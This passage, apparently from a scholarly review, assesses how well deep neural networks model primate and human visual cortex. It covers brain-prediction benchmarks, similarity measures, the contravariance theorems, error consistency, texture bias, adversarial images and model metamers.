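These scores are correlations, so 0.80 corresponds to 64% of the explainable variance. The 2014 result for IT, 48.5%, corresponds to a correlation of about 0.70. Better networks may not explain the whole gap, because the monkeys, images and fitting methods also differed.

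A network can also predict cortical activity without being trained on a task, if it is trained on enough recordings. In *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters*, networks trained only on functional MRI recordings rivalled task-trained networks at predicting activity in areas that respond to faces, bodies, written words and scenes. This weakens Yamins and colleagues' argument that networks trained to recognise objects predict IT because IT itself developed for recognising objects.

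### When better recognition stops helping

For several years, networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted activity in inferior temporal cortex (IT) better. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023) found in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* that this trend had reversed. On three IT datasets from Brain-Score, a public ranking of vision models, predictions had become worse as ImageNet accuracy improved. The same happened when they tested 135 networks on recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys. One network with 74.3% accuracy predicted the activity of these neurons as well as another with 84.9%.

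*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) puts the turning point on Brain-Score at about 70% accuracy, where the best networks explained roughly half the variance in IT. In another test, a 2023 network that outperformed people on ImageNet predicted IT no better than one from 2019. The amount of training data helped to explain differences in how well the less accurate networks predicted IT, but neither data, size nor architecture helped to explain those differences among the more accurate networks.

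They think this happens because highly accurate networks rely on features that primates don't use. The monkeys in the 2023 study had looked at many points in each image, so the recordings showed which parts of the image made the neurons respond. The neurons responded to faces, other objects and things that usually accompany faces, whereas the best-fitting units of a highly accurate network responded strongly to the background. Backgrounds help a network classify ImageNet images, because a photograph of a boat usually contains water, but a network that depends on them is less likely to represent the boat as IT does.

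To test this, the 2023 team retrained six networks, rewarding them for relying on the parts of an image that people found useful for recognising the object. People had marked these parts in about 200,000 images. The retrained networks predicted IT better than any of the others, although their architectures were standard. This supports the explanation, but each monkey had seen only 14 images, and the neurons came from regions chosen for their response to faces.

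Gokce and colleagues found no reversal: accuracy and alignment rose together in every brain region and group of sensors. Among ImageNet-trained models with at least 40% accuracy, the correlation was 0.67. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the correlation could be positive overall if alignment rose between 40% and 70% accuracy and then fell above 70%. The models in this part of the study had also learned from at most 1.4 million images, whereas the 2025 comparison included networks trained on far larger collections from the internet. Linsley and colleagues traced the trend through the networks that best predicted the brain at each level of accuracy, while Gokce and colleagues calculated correlations across all their models. The levelling off is well supported, but whether scores then fall appears to depend on which networks and recordings researchers choose.

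Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, also found that models that perform better align more closely with brain activity. They compared 594 vision models and 36 language models with functional MRI recordings of people looking at photographs. Like RSA, their measure, centred kernel alignment, compares which stimuli produce similar responses in each system, without fitting one system to the other. Among vision models, alignment had a correlation of 0.53 with ImageNet accuracy, so accuracy accounted for about 28% of the variance in alignment.

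The correlation for language models was much higher, at 0.89, but is harder to interpret. The models received captions of the photographs that people were viewing, so the result is more about how the brain represents the content of a scene than how it processes language. The sample of models was also small, and many came from the same families, in which larger models tend to have both more training and better test scores.

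Shen and colleagues report that alignment rose before performance during training, and suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards greater ability. The order alone doesn't show that they are necessary. A network might learn general features early that raise its alignment but aren't needed for its later progress.

### What researchers have and haven't tested

Most of the evidence is about how the ventral stream responds to a brief look at a still image. Kar and DiCarlo limit core object recognition to the central 10 degrees of the visual field, about the width of a fist at arm's length, and to less than 200 milliseconds of viewing. They expect longer viewing to need further mechanisms, including ones that direct the eyes. Most of the studies they review keep attention in a default state. Many tests average each neuron's response over time, so they can't detect failures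 like AlexNet's poor match to the late part of IT's response.

The choice of images also limits the results. None of AlexNet's layers matched the brain's place-selective area in the 2014 RSA study, but most of the study's images showed single objects with no scene around them. Networks have since predicted activity in scene-selective cortex well when tested with natural photographs.

Researchers have done less work on the dorsal stream, a second visual pathway that handles motion and guides action. *STSBench* notes that comparatively few studies of it have used natural videos. In one that did, Patrick Mineault and colleagues compared networks trained to recognise actions with a network trained to estimate its own movement through a scene. They concluded that estimating self-motion better explains what the dorsal stream does. Training on object recognition is therefore unlikely to provide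 a model for every visual area.

Some studies now cover the whole cortex. In *Neural Functional Alignment Space*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 45 vision, audio and language models with functional MRI recordings. Vision models best matched areas at the back of the brain, audio models the side of the temporal lobe, and language models parts of the prefrontal cortex. However, their index divides a region's average score by how much the scores vary between models, so it depends on consistency as well as accuracy. A region where every model explains about 2% of the variance, give or take 0.5 percentage points, would rank above one where they explain 20%, give or take 10 points.

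There is much less evidence outside perception and language. In 2015 David Sussillo and colleagues trained recurrent networks to produce the muscle activity of reaching monkeys, and the networks' activity came to resemble that of motor cortex. Planning and social reasoning are harder to test in this way, because two people given the same problem may think about different things, and it is not obvious when a network's activity should match their brain activity.

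## Does a high prediction score show that a network computes as cortex does?

A network that computes as cortex does should predict cortical activity well, but one that computes differently might too. The more easily a wrong model can get a high score, the weaker the score is as evidence that a network computes as cortex does.

### Different networks with similar scores

Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared nine convolutional networks with functional MRI recordings of 24 people looking at 62 images. The networks had 8 to 201 layers and 1.2 million to 138 million weights. The team added a step to RSA, adjusting how much each layer's main features counted to bring the network's similarities closer to those in IT, and tested the result on new images and new people. The table shows the share of the explainable variance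 in IT's similarities that the average network accounted for.

| | Features not adjusted | Features adjusted to fit IT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained networks | 12% | 21% |
| Networks trained to name objects | 19% | 48% |

After training and fitting, the nine networks differed from one another no more than individual people did, and deeper networks had no advantage. Before fitting, the networks differed more.

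Larger comparisons have had similar results. In 2024 Colin Conwell and colleagues compared 224 networks and found that convolutional networks and transformers predicted visual cortex about equally well when other factors were the same. The variety of training images made more difference. In *System Identification of Neural Systems*, Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023) found that the Brain-Score results of 15 networks had a standard deviation of only about 0.02 in V2, V4 and IT. A few networks predicted V1 clearly better than the rest, but their designers had built known properties of V1 into them.

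Networks may score alike because the scores mostly reflect what they have in common. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, found that the dimensions shared by many different networks best matched the human brain. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of these dimensions had little effect on its similarity to the brain. Strongly represented features can also dominate a comparison. *Representation Biases* describes how networks tend to represent features more strongly when they are simpler or more common in the training data, even when those features matter no more to the task.

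### What an untrained network can predict

In Storrs and colleagues' study, untrained networks, which have random weights and can't recognise anything, explained 21% of the explainable variance after fitting. Trained networks without fitting explained slightly less.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026) point out in *Contravariance Theory* that random weights don't make a network a random function of its input. A convolutional network with random filters still processes each patch of the image separately and combines neighbouring patches as the signal moves through its layers. Two photographs with similar outlines will therefore tend to produce similar activity, as they do in the brain.

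Training still improves prediction. In Storrs and colleagues' study, it more than doubled the fitted networks' score, from 21% to 48%. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* also found that a trained network predicted responses in areas for faces, bodies and places much better than the same network with random weights. But because untrained networks can already predict some of the response, the gain over an untrained network of the same design is a fairer measure of what learning contributes than the full score. Headline scores rarely include this comparison.

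### Putting a network in place of the brain

Nobody knows exactly how cortex computes, so researchers can't check directly whether the highest-scoring model is the right one. Han and colleagues avoided this problem by using a known network as the target in place of a brain. They recorded from up to 3,000 units in one layer of the target, as if the units were neurons, and tested which of six candidate networks best predicted their activity. One candidate always had the same architecture as the target, usually trained from different starting weights. The recordings had no noise, which made the target much easier to identify than a brain would be.

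Linear predictivity identified the right architecture for most layers, but for several layers of three of the networks, a wrong one had the highest score. For example, it sometimes identified ResNet18, a feedforward network, as CORnet-S, which has loops. Some researchers have treated better predictions from recurrent networks as evidence that cortex uses loops, but this mistake shows that such predictions are weak evidence by themselves. The evidence from the delays that Kar and colleagues measured in IT doesn't depend on comparing scores.

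Centred kernel alignment, which involves no fitting, gave the right network the highest score every time. Han and colleagues also ran a test in which they removed the target's own architecture from the candidates and asked only whether the target was a convolutional network or a transformer. With 12 candidates of one kind and 14 of the other, neither method could reliably tell the two kinds apart for many of the layers. This test is closer to real research because no candidate is an exact copy of cortex.

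Han and colleagues also found that AlexNet predicted monkey cortex at least as well as it predicted another AlexNet. A better model of cortex may therefore score only slightly higher than AlexNet on this measure. Natural photographs distinguished the candidate models better than the textures and noise patterns that Brain-Score used for V1 and V2, and recording from more units also helped.

Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, ran a similar test with realistic noise, using people's judgements instead of brain activity. The judgements came from an earlier experiment in which people saw three photographs and chose the odd one out. Avitan and Golan fitted 20 vision networks to 4.5 million of these choices, then adjusted each network so that its simulated choices were as variable as people's. They used each network in turn to generate a new set of choices,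 refitted all 20 networks, and compared how well each predicted the new choices.

With a few thousand simulated choices, the network that had generated them predicted the choices best less than 20% of the time. With 100,000 choices the figure was below 50%, and with 4.2 million it was still below 80%. Guessing would identify the right network 5% of the time. The mistakes were also uneven, with a version of CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, often predicting best when another network had produced the data. In a larger set of 30 networks, the best predictor was of the right broad type, convolutional or transformer, only about 70% of the time.

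The errors came largely from fitting the networks to people's choices. The fitting changed which images some networks treated as similar, which made different networks' answers more alike. Restricting the fit made the right network easier to identify but lowered every network's accuracy. Avitan and Golan caution that their results don't show how serious this problem is for brain recordings, which contain many continuous measurements rather than single choices.

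A model can also predict responses to new examples of familiar stimuli but fail on a new kind of stimulus. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026) used a simulated zebrafish with a known neural circuit. An automated search guided by a language model found programs that predicted the simulated activity extremely accurately on ordinary test data but failed on unfamiliar types of stimuli. The search recovered the mechanism once it was given information about the circuit's structure. For real cortex, such information has to come from anatomy.

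The network layers that best match a neuron can also change with the stimuli. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reports that V4 neurons often matched a combination of two or three layers, and that the best layers for natural images were often not the best for synthetic images.

### Predicting for the wrong reason

Even a prediction that holds up on new images can rest on a feature that merely accompanies the one the brain uses. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) shows how this can happen with RSA. Each object can be plotted as a point according to two of its visible features. One system treats two objects as similar if their points are close together. Another compares only the points' directions from the origin, so it treats a near point and a far point in the same direction as identical.

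Dujmović and colleagues arranged the points for a set of birds and bicycles so that closeness and direction gave nearly the same similarities. The two systems then had a high RSA score, although they computed different things. For a set of dogs and aeroplanes, closeness and direction gave different similarities, and the score was low even though neither system had changed. The team reports the same two problems in comparisons involving recordings from monkey and human cortex.

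Linear predictivity has a similar weakness. In *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment*, Malhotra and Bowers (2024) re-examined recordings that Brain-Score uses, taken from the IT cortex of monkeys viewing objects on random backgrounds. They fitted the usual weighted sums, then tested them by giving the network either the same image the monkey saw or the same object from the same angle on a different background. Changing the background cut the variance explained by more than half in the four networks they tested.

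This is good evidence that the score doesn't measure only object recognition, but weaker evidence that the networks use different features from IT. If a neuron in IT responds partly to the background, even a perfect model of that neuron would predict its response less well if it were given an image with the wrong background. To test whether the features differ, researchers would also need to change the background that the monkey sees and compare how much the responses of the neurons and the network's units change.

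Some high scores in language studies have simpler explanations than a shared way of computing. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi, Nima Hadidi and colleagues re-examined the three datasets that Schrimpf and colleagues had used to compare language models with the brain. Earlier analyses had shuffled the recordings before splitting them into fitting and test data, so the fitting data often included sentences close to a test sentence in the same passage. Brain activity at nearby moments tends to be similar whatever a person is reading. A simple feature that encoded only closeness in time predicted the activity better than the language models did.

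The team then kept neighbouring sentences together and analysed recordings of people reading short passages. Untrained language models explained nothing beyond the length of a sentence and its position in the passage. These two features and the meanings of individual words accounted for most of what trained models explained. Sentence structure and the way context changes a word's meaning added a little. Other datasets may leave more for a language model to explain, and López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study in which specific linguistic properties genuinely contributed to the match.

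### The dispute over grid cells

Networks can also resemble the brain because of choices their designers made. Grid cells, in a part of cortex next to the hippocampus, fire whenever an animal reaches one of many places that form a regular triangular pattern across the floor. In 2018 two teams trained recurrent networks to track an animal's position from its movements, and some units developed grid-like activity. This suggested that the brain has grid cells because they are a good solution to the same task.

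Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues tested that explanation in 2022 by training more than 11,000 networks with different designs. Nearly 90% learned to track position, but only about a tenth of those developed grid-like units. Whether they did depended heavily on how the designers encoded the correct position. Grids appeared when the network had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells whose responses had a central peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition, but not with more realistic place cells or plain coordinates.

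Ben Sorscher and colleagues, who had worked on some of the earlier models, replied that this was no surprise. Their theory had already predicted which encodings would produce grids, and the results matched. Both sides can be right about the simulations. If grids require a certain encoding, the simulations show what that encoding produces, but the need to track position doesn't explain grid cells by itself. Researchers still have to show that the brain uses such an encoding or something with the same effect.

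### Matching a brain as well as another brain does

People's brains differ, so it is unreasonable to expect a network to match one person's brain perfectly. In 2025 Jenelle Feather and colleagues proposed a standard that allows for this variation, the NeuroAI Turing Test. A model passes if its behaviour and internal activity resemble a brain's as closely as another brain's do, measured by the same method. The usual noise ceiling, by contrast, involves only one brain.

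Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026), in *Only Brains Align with Brains*, applied the standard for internal activity to 47 vision networks. Ten people had watched 1,102 three-second videos during functional MRI. For 19 visual areas, the team used 1,000 of the videos to choose layers and fit weighted sums, then tested them on the other 102.

The networks varied in architecture and training. The V-JEPA 2 family, trained to predict hidden parts of videos, had the highest overall scores on both linear predictivity and RSA. Networks trained to match images with captions came close, as did one trained to work out the three-dimensional layout of scenes. In most areas, the team could not meaningfully separate the scores of several networks from the best score.

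The best networks equalled or beat the brain-to-brain score in almost every area on linear predictivity, but not on RSA. Matching that score on linear predictivity is easier than it sounds, because noise in both scans lowers the score when one person's brain activity predicts another's, whereas a network's activity has no scanner noise. Höfling and colleagues therefore calculated a second standard, in which the average activity of nine people predicts the tenth person's. Averaging removes much of the noise, so this standard was substantially higher.

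### How each area relates to the others

Höfling and colleagues then used a stricter test. One person's V1 closely resembles another person's V1, but it is somewhat less similar to the other person's V2 and even less similar to more distant areas. A network layer that stands for V1 should show the same pattern. The scores below are invented to show how the test works.

| Compared with a second person's | V1 | V4 | MT |
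|---|---|---|---|
| First person's V1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Network A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Network B | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

An ordinary comparison with V1 gives both networks 0.9. The new test correlates a network's whole row with the first person's row, which gives 0.98 for network A and 0.19 for network B. Network B may contain features useful for predicting V1, but it contains features of MT just as much, so it isn't specifically a model of V1.

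The real patterns, which covered all 19 areas, were similar across people but differed between areas. The team also compared them with the density of nerve fibres between areas, estimated from brain scans of 1,065 people. The patterns matched the fibre densities better than chance in six areas, including V1, V2 and V3. This suggests that the patterns partly reflect how the brain is wired, at least in early areas.

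None of the networks reproduced the patterns as well as another person's brain did. Networks with the best ordinary scores often reproduced them poorly, and the V-JEPA networks had low pattern scores for most areas. When Höfling and colleagues required a network to be among the best on both measures, far fewer candidates remained for most areas.

Their main analysis used RSA, and Yamins and Nayebi explain why RSA can understate similarity. It can give a low score to two networks with the same features if one has many more copies of some of them, while a weighted sum can correct for the copies. Uneven sampling of neurons has the same effect. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the V-JEPA networks matched V1 and higher areas about equally well with linear predictivity, which is the problem network B illustrates.

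Differences in timing within a clip had little effect on the test, because Höfling and colleagues averaged each network's activity over the whole video and functional MRI is slow. A network that passed could still differ from cortex in its circuits. Failure is more informative, because a network that predicts every area equally well can be useful for predicting recordings without being a good model of any one area.

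### Do hard tasks leave only a few solutions?

The most ambitious reply to these doubts is that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so a network and a brain that both perform a difficult task are likely to do it in similar ways. Rosa Cao and Daniel Yamins developed this argument in 2024 and called it the contravariance principle. For example, many different networks can tell light photographs from dark ones, but far fewer networks of a given size can recognise thousands of objects from any angle. Any two that can are therefore more likely to resemble each other.

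If the argument is right, similar scores are less worrying, because different architectures would predict cortex equally well by having converged on much the same representation as cortex. Storrs and colleagues' results fit this explanation, but they also fit Höfling and colleagues' suggestion that networks and brains may share general-purpose features that suit almost any natural image, while differing in the features that matter most for the task. That suggestion more easily explains why the networks that Linsley and colleagues studied became worse at predicting IT as they became better at recognising objects.

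Cao and Yamins argued for the principle informally, without defining how hard a task is or how to count its solutions. Yamins and Nayebi have now proved versions of it for artificial networks. They begin by defining two kinds of match between layers. Two layers match weakly if the activity of each unit in one equals a weighted sum of the activities of the other's units, plus a constant. They match strongly if each unit in one layer has a partner in the other with the same activity, apart from scale. Linear predictivity measures the weak kind, while Khosla and colleagues' test of axes, which paired single units, is closer to the strong kind.

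### From matching layers to matching units

The first theorem shows that a weak match in two successive layers can force a strong match in the earlier one. The reason is rectification, or a function like it. Suppose a layer of network A has two units with totals z₁ and z₂, and the corresponding units in network B have totals z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Before rectification the layers match weakly, because you can calculate either pair of totals from the other. After rectification, which turns negative totals into zero, you can't:

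| Totals in A | Outputs of A | Totals in B | Outputs of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| −1, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0, 0 | −2, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last two rows, B's outputs are identical and A's are not. If A's next layer uses the second unit, it can respond differently to these two inputs, but B's next layer can't. The next layers therefore don't match, even weakly. So if both pairs of layers do match weakly, B's units can't be mixtures of A's in this way.

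This works only for units that the network really uses. With rectification, a unit counts as used if the inputs push its total both above and below zero and the next layer gives its output some weight. Let d be the number of units in the layer of network A, and m the smallest number of used units with which any network of that design could do the task equally well. The share of A's units that have an exact partner in B, which Yamins and Nayebi call AxisAlign, then satisfies

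AxisAlign ≥ m / d

If the task requires 80 units and the layer has 100, at least 80% of the units have partners. If the task requires only 10, the theorem guarantees 10%, although the real figure may be higher. Harder tasks leave less freedom under the theorem because they raise m.

A second theorem explains why earlier layers should match. If two networks have no redundant units and match weakly at a late layer, then, except in extremely rare cases, their units match strongly in every earlier layer compared. Yamins and Nayebi call this zippering. The name comes from an earlier experiment with copies of an AlexNet-like network trained from different starting weights. The copies matched closely before rectification in each layer, less closely after it, and closely again at the start of the next layer.

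Real networks never match exactly, so both theorems have approximate versions. For the first, the guarantee becomes

share of units roughly matched ≥ m/d − (‖W‖ω₁ + ω₂)² / (κ²d)

Here ω₁ and ω₂ are the mismatches that remain in the two layers, ‖W‖ is the size of the weights between them in network B, and κ depends on the networks being compared and on how closely partners must agree. Small mismatches lower the right-hand side only slightly, but large ones bring it to zero or below, where the inequality guarantees nothing. In the approximate version of zippering, mismatches can also grow from layer to layer. If the mismatch could double at each of five layers, its square, which is the relevant quantity, could grow about a thousandfold.

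### Does cortex meet the conditions?

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks, and that the choice of comparison method matters less than people think. But their proofs are about pairs of artificial networks, and cortex may not meet the proofs' conditions.

The first difficulty is that the theorems require an exact or nearly exact match across whole layers, but the best networks in the IT comparisons that Linsley and colleagues reviewed explained only about half the variance. Chen and Bonner found that fewer than ten of a network's dimensions can produce most of its score, so even this partial match may not extend across a whole layer. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated κ for any standard architecture, so nobody can yet say how much mismatch the first guarantee would tolerate.

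Nobody has measured m for a realistic task either. Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in trained networks, partly because language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the extra units are useful. But vision networks usually lose little accuracy when researchers delete a few random units, so some units are probably dispensable. One could estimate m by retraining a network with narrower and narrower layers until its performance drops.

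Zippering also requires that no units be redundant. Cortex has many neurons with similar responses. The theory can treat exact copies as a single axis, but these neurons are rarely exact copies. Yamins and Nayebi leave the question open, but speculate that evolution favours minimal brains because they save energy. But brains also need protection against noise and injury, which favours spare neurons.

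The theorems also depend on the function each unit applies to its input. The main proofs cover rectification and a smoothed version of it. Yamins and Nayebi extend them to parts of transformers and expect them to hold for several other functions and for recurrent networks. The theorems are harder to apply to a cortical neuron, because its dendrites also transform their inputs. If one neuron computes what would take many units, it isn't clear that its firing rate is the kind of axis the theorems describe.

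In transformers, the theorems single out axes in parts of each block, but not in the running total that successive blocks add to. A search for matching units in the running total could therefore miss ones that exist elsewhere in the network.

The two systems must also solve the same task. Recognising ImageNet photographs is at best a small part of what visual cortex does, and a network can do it partly by using the backgrounds. The argument is a reason to prefer rich, natural tasks, which Yamins and Nayebi recommend, but it doesn't show that the tasks researchers now use are close enough to those that shaped cortex.

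There is some direct evidence that hard tasks make solutions more alike. In 2025 Ann Huang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on tasks of varying difficulty. On harder tasks, networks with different starting weights developed more similar activity, but their weights became more different. In 2004 Astrid Prinz and colleagues simulated millions of versions of a small neural circuit that controls a stomach rhythm in crabs and lobsters. They also found that circuits with very different connection strengths could produce nearly identical rhythms. A hard task might therefore make a network's activity resemble that of cortex without making its connections similar.

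## Do the networks see and make mistakes as people do?

If a network is a good model of visual cortex, it should make mistakes on the same images as people do. Two students who get the same exam questions right may both just know the subject, but if they also get the same ones wrong, they probably reasoned alike or learned from the same source. Mistakes are useful for comparing networks with people for the same reason, especially since both recognise ordinary photographs almost perfectly.

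Similar mistakes don't prove that two systems work the same way. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two procedures that put a list in the same order by different steps. They treat similar errors as necessary for a shared strategy but not sufficient.

### Missing the same images

Two accurate observers will agree on most images by chance, so researchers need to know how far their agreement exceeds that. If the observers' accuracies are p₁ and p₂ and their errors are unrelated, the share of images that both get right or both get wrong should be

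c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Two observers who are each 80% correct will both be right on 64% of images and both wrong on 4%, so they agree on 68% by chance. Error consistency, written κ, compares this with the agreement actually observed:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose each observer misses 20 of 100 images:

| Images both miss | Images both get right | Agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
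| 0 | 60 | 60% | −0.25 |
| 4 | 64 | 68% | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 100% | 1 |

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved that when two observers are equally accurate, the expected κ is 0.5 if one copies half of the other's responses and answers independently the rest of the time.

If two observers differ in accuracy, κ can't reach 1. For observers who are 95% and 60% correct, it can't exceed about 0.15, even if the better one misses only images that the other also misses. κ also does not depend on which wrong answer each observer gives, so a person who calls a cat a dog is counted as agreeing with a network that calls it a truck.

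Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 convolutional networks and CORnet-S, the small network with loops, with people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. On 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, κ averaged 0.331 between people. It was 0.068 between people and ResNet-50, a standard feedforward network, 0.066 between people and CORnet-S, and 0.080 between people and the much older AlexNet. CORnet-S had the leading brain-prediction score at the time, but its errors were far more like ResNet-50's (κ = 0.711) than people's.

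Networks that were more accurate on ImageNet made more human-like errors on silhouettes, but not on line drawings or on the images with mixed shapes and surfaces. On ordinary photographs their errors were less human-like.

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) described a larger comparison, with 85,120 responses from 90 people. The best networks were now more accurate than people on most of the 17 sets of altered or unusual images, but they still got different images wrong than people did. Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) reported in *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* that the error consistency between people and even the best of the 52 networks was about half the consistency between one person and another.

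Klein and colleagues repeatedly resampled the responses to see how much these scores could vary by chance. The gap between people and networks remained, and the overall ranking of the networks stayed much the same, but many of the differences between networks were too small to show reliably which was more human-like. On Brain-Score's version of the test, any of the networks ranked second to tenth could have been second. With 400 images, the uncertainty in a single κ spans about 0.2, so Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per observer.

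### Texture and shape

Networks may misclassify different images than people do because they rely on different features. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using images such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% of people's matched the shape, compared with 42.9% of AlexNet's and 22.1% of ResNet-50's.

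The preference for texture came largely from the training images. A network that could only use patches of nine by nine pixels, too small to show an object's overall shape, still had the right category among its top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet photographs. The team then repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer gave away the category. Even when trained on these images, the patch network scored only 10% on them. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81% of the time, so its architecture does not force it to prefer texture.

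Some newer models are even closer to people. In 2023 Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported that a transformer with 22 billion weights, trained on about four billion images, chose the shape 87% of the time. *Intriguing properties of generative classifiers* (2023) reports 99% for Imagen, a program that makes pictures from captions. Researchers classify an image with Imagen by adding noise to the image and finding which category name best helps the program remove the noise.

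But the test may exaggerate the difference between networks and people. The texture covered the background as well as the object, and *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that ResNet-50 preferred texture less when the background was white. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025), Burgert, Stoll and colleagues add that people answered by clicking on icons of object outlines, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. The textures also contained pieces of shape, such as parts of outlines.

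Burgert and colleagues removed one kind of information from images at a time instead of setting shape against texture. They cut the images into a grid and shuffled the pieces, or smoothed away fine texture while keeping the edges. The table shows how accurate 20 people and several networks remained, as a share of their original accuracy.

| | 3 × 3 pieces shuffled | 6 × 6 pieces shuffled | Texture smoothed |
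|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP transformer | 96% | 76% | 95% |

Shuffling small pieces leaves most of the texture intact, so a network that relied only on texture should have kept most of its accuracy. But the basic ResNet-50 lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy, which suggests that it relied heavily on local shape, such as the outline of an ear. The two experiments measure different things, however, since a network can need local shape to recognise ordinary photographs and still follow texture when shape and texture conflict. Shuffling also adds false edges, which could reduce accuracy for reasons unrelated to shape.

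In 2018 Nicholas Baker and colleagues also found evidence that networks rely on local shape. They altered silhouettes of objects such as camels. Making the outline jagged impaired the networks' recognition more than rearranging the parts did, while the opposite was true for people. Even a network that relies more on shape than on texture may therefore use shape differently from people.

### Images that fool networks

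Networks and people differ more dramatically on adversarial images. To make one, you calculate how each pixel affects the network's score for a wrong category, then change every pixel slightly in the direction that raises that score. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers, so many tiny effects can add up to a large one. Wichmann and Geirhos made three versions of a photograph of bananas, changing each pixel by at most 1% of the brightness range. People still see bananas in all three, but ResNet-50 classified them as a baseball, a power drill and a crocodile.

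Wichmann and Geirhos conjecture that no change this small could make people see a crocodile. In a 2018 experiment by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, adversarial changes did influence people's choices. Wichmann and Geirhos discount this result because the experiment used larger changes, pairs of similar categories, and images shown for only about 70 milliseconds. People were already making many mistakes under those conditions.

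Later experiments found effects with longer viewing. In 2023 Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two altered copies of a photograph and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People chose the copy altered towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. In the same year, Guy Gaziv and colleagues used networks trained to resist adversarial images to design larger but still modest changes, which often made people name a different category. People are therefore sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but nobody has shown that a change of 1% can make people mistake bananas for a crocodile.

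Single neurons seem to be less robust than the whole animal. In 2022 Chong Guo and colleagues designed adversarial changes to images for neurons in monkey IT, and found that the neurons were about as sensitive as units in networks trained to resist such changes. A monkey could still see the object correctly if its perception depends on many neurons and a change that strongly alters one neuron's response has little effect on the rest. The extreme fragility of standard networks is evidence against them as models of perception, but a fragile unit isn't necessarily a poor model of an IT neuron.

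### Images that only the network treats as the same

Model metamers are images that look different to people but produce almost the same response in a network, the reverse of adversarial images. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are lights with different mixtures of wavelengths that look the same. In 2023 Jenelle Feather and colleagues made model metamers by recording the response of a network layer to a natural image, then adjusting the pixels of a random noise image until the layer responded almost exactly as it had to the original. The network then gave both images the same label.

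If a late layer of a network represents objects as the inferior temporal cortex (IT) does, then metamers, which are images that produce the same activity in that layer, should look like the same object to people. Most of the networks tested failed this test, whether or not they had learned from labels. People could usually recognise metamers made from early layers, but those made from late layers often looked like meaningless noise. The same happened with sounds and networks trained on hearing.

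Having metamers isn't in itself a flaw, because any system that recognises a dog from many angles has to ignore some differences between images. People have metamers too, particularly at the edge of vision. But other networks often couldn't recognise a network's metamers either, which suggests that each network also ignores its own particular set of differences, beyond what the task requires. Training on adversarial images made the metamers easier for people to recognise. Brain-prediction scores didn't reliably predict which networks had recognisable metamers, so this test detects a failure that those scores miss.

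### Controlled experiments or prediction contests?

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that such failures are typical. They say that deep networks account for almost no findings from the psychology of vision, and describe many that the networks tested had missed:

- **Relations between parts.** People learned figures made of short lines. If one line moved from above its neighbour to below it, they rarely mistook the result for the original. They often did so when two lines moved without changing any such relation, although more pixels had changed. Networks confused both versions with the original, even after training on relations of this kind.
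- **Uncrowding.** It is hard to judge whether one short line is to the left or right of another when a square surrounds them. Adding more squares alongside makes it easier again, probably because people group the squares together and separate them from the lines. Standard networks don't show this improvement.
- **Same or different.** Networks learned to say whether two shapes were identical, but failed on some new styles of drawing. People need no training for this.
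- **Learning from shape.** People who learned new categories relied on shape, and couldn't learn some categories from other clues, such as the colour of one segment. Networks preferred those other clues, even after training that had taught them to rely on shape.

Bowers and colleagues blame the way researchers evaluate models. In what they call a prediction-based experiment, the images vary in many ways at once and each model gets one score for how well it predicts the responses. A model can predict responses well without sharing the mechanism that produces them, just as a digital clock can perfectly predict the time on a mechanical one. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one property of the images to test a hypothesis about what the system uses. Brain-Score includes data from controlled experiments on altered images, but it averages over the conditions, so its score can't show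 whether a network responds to each change as people do.

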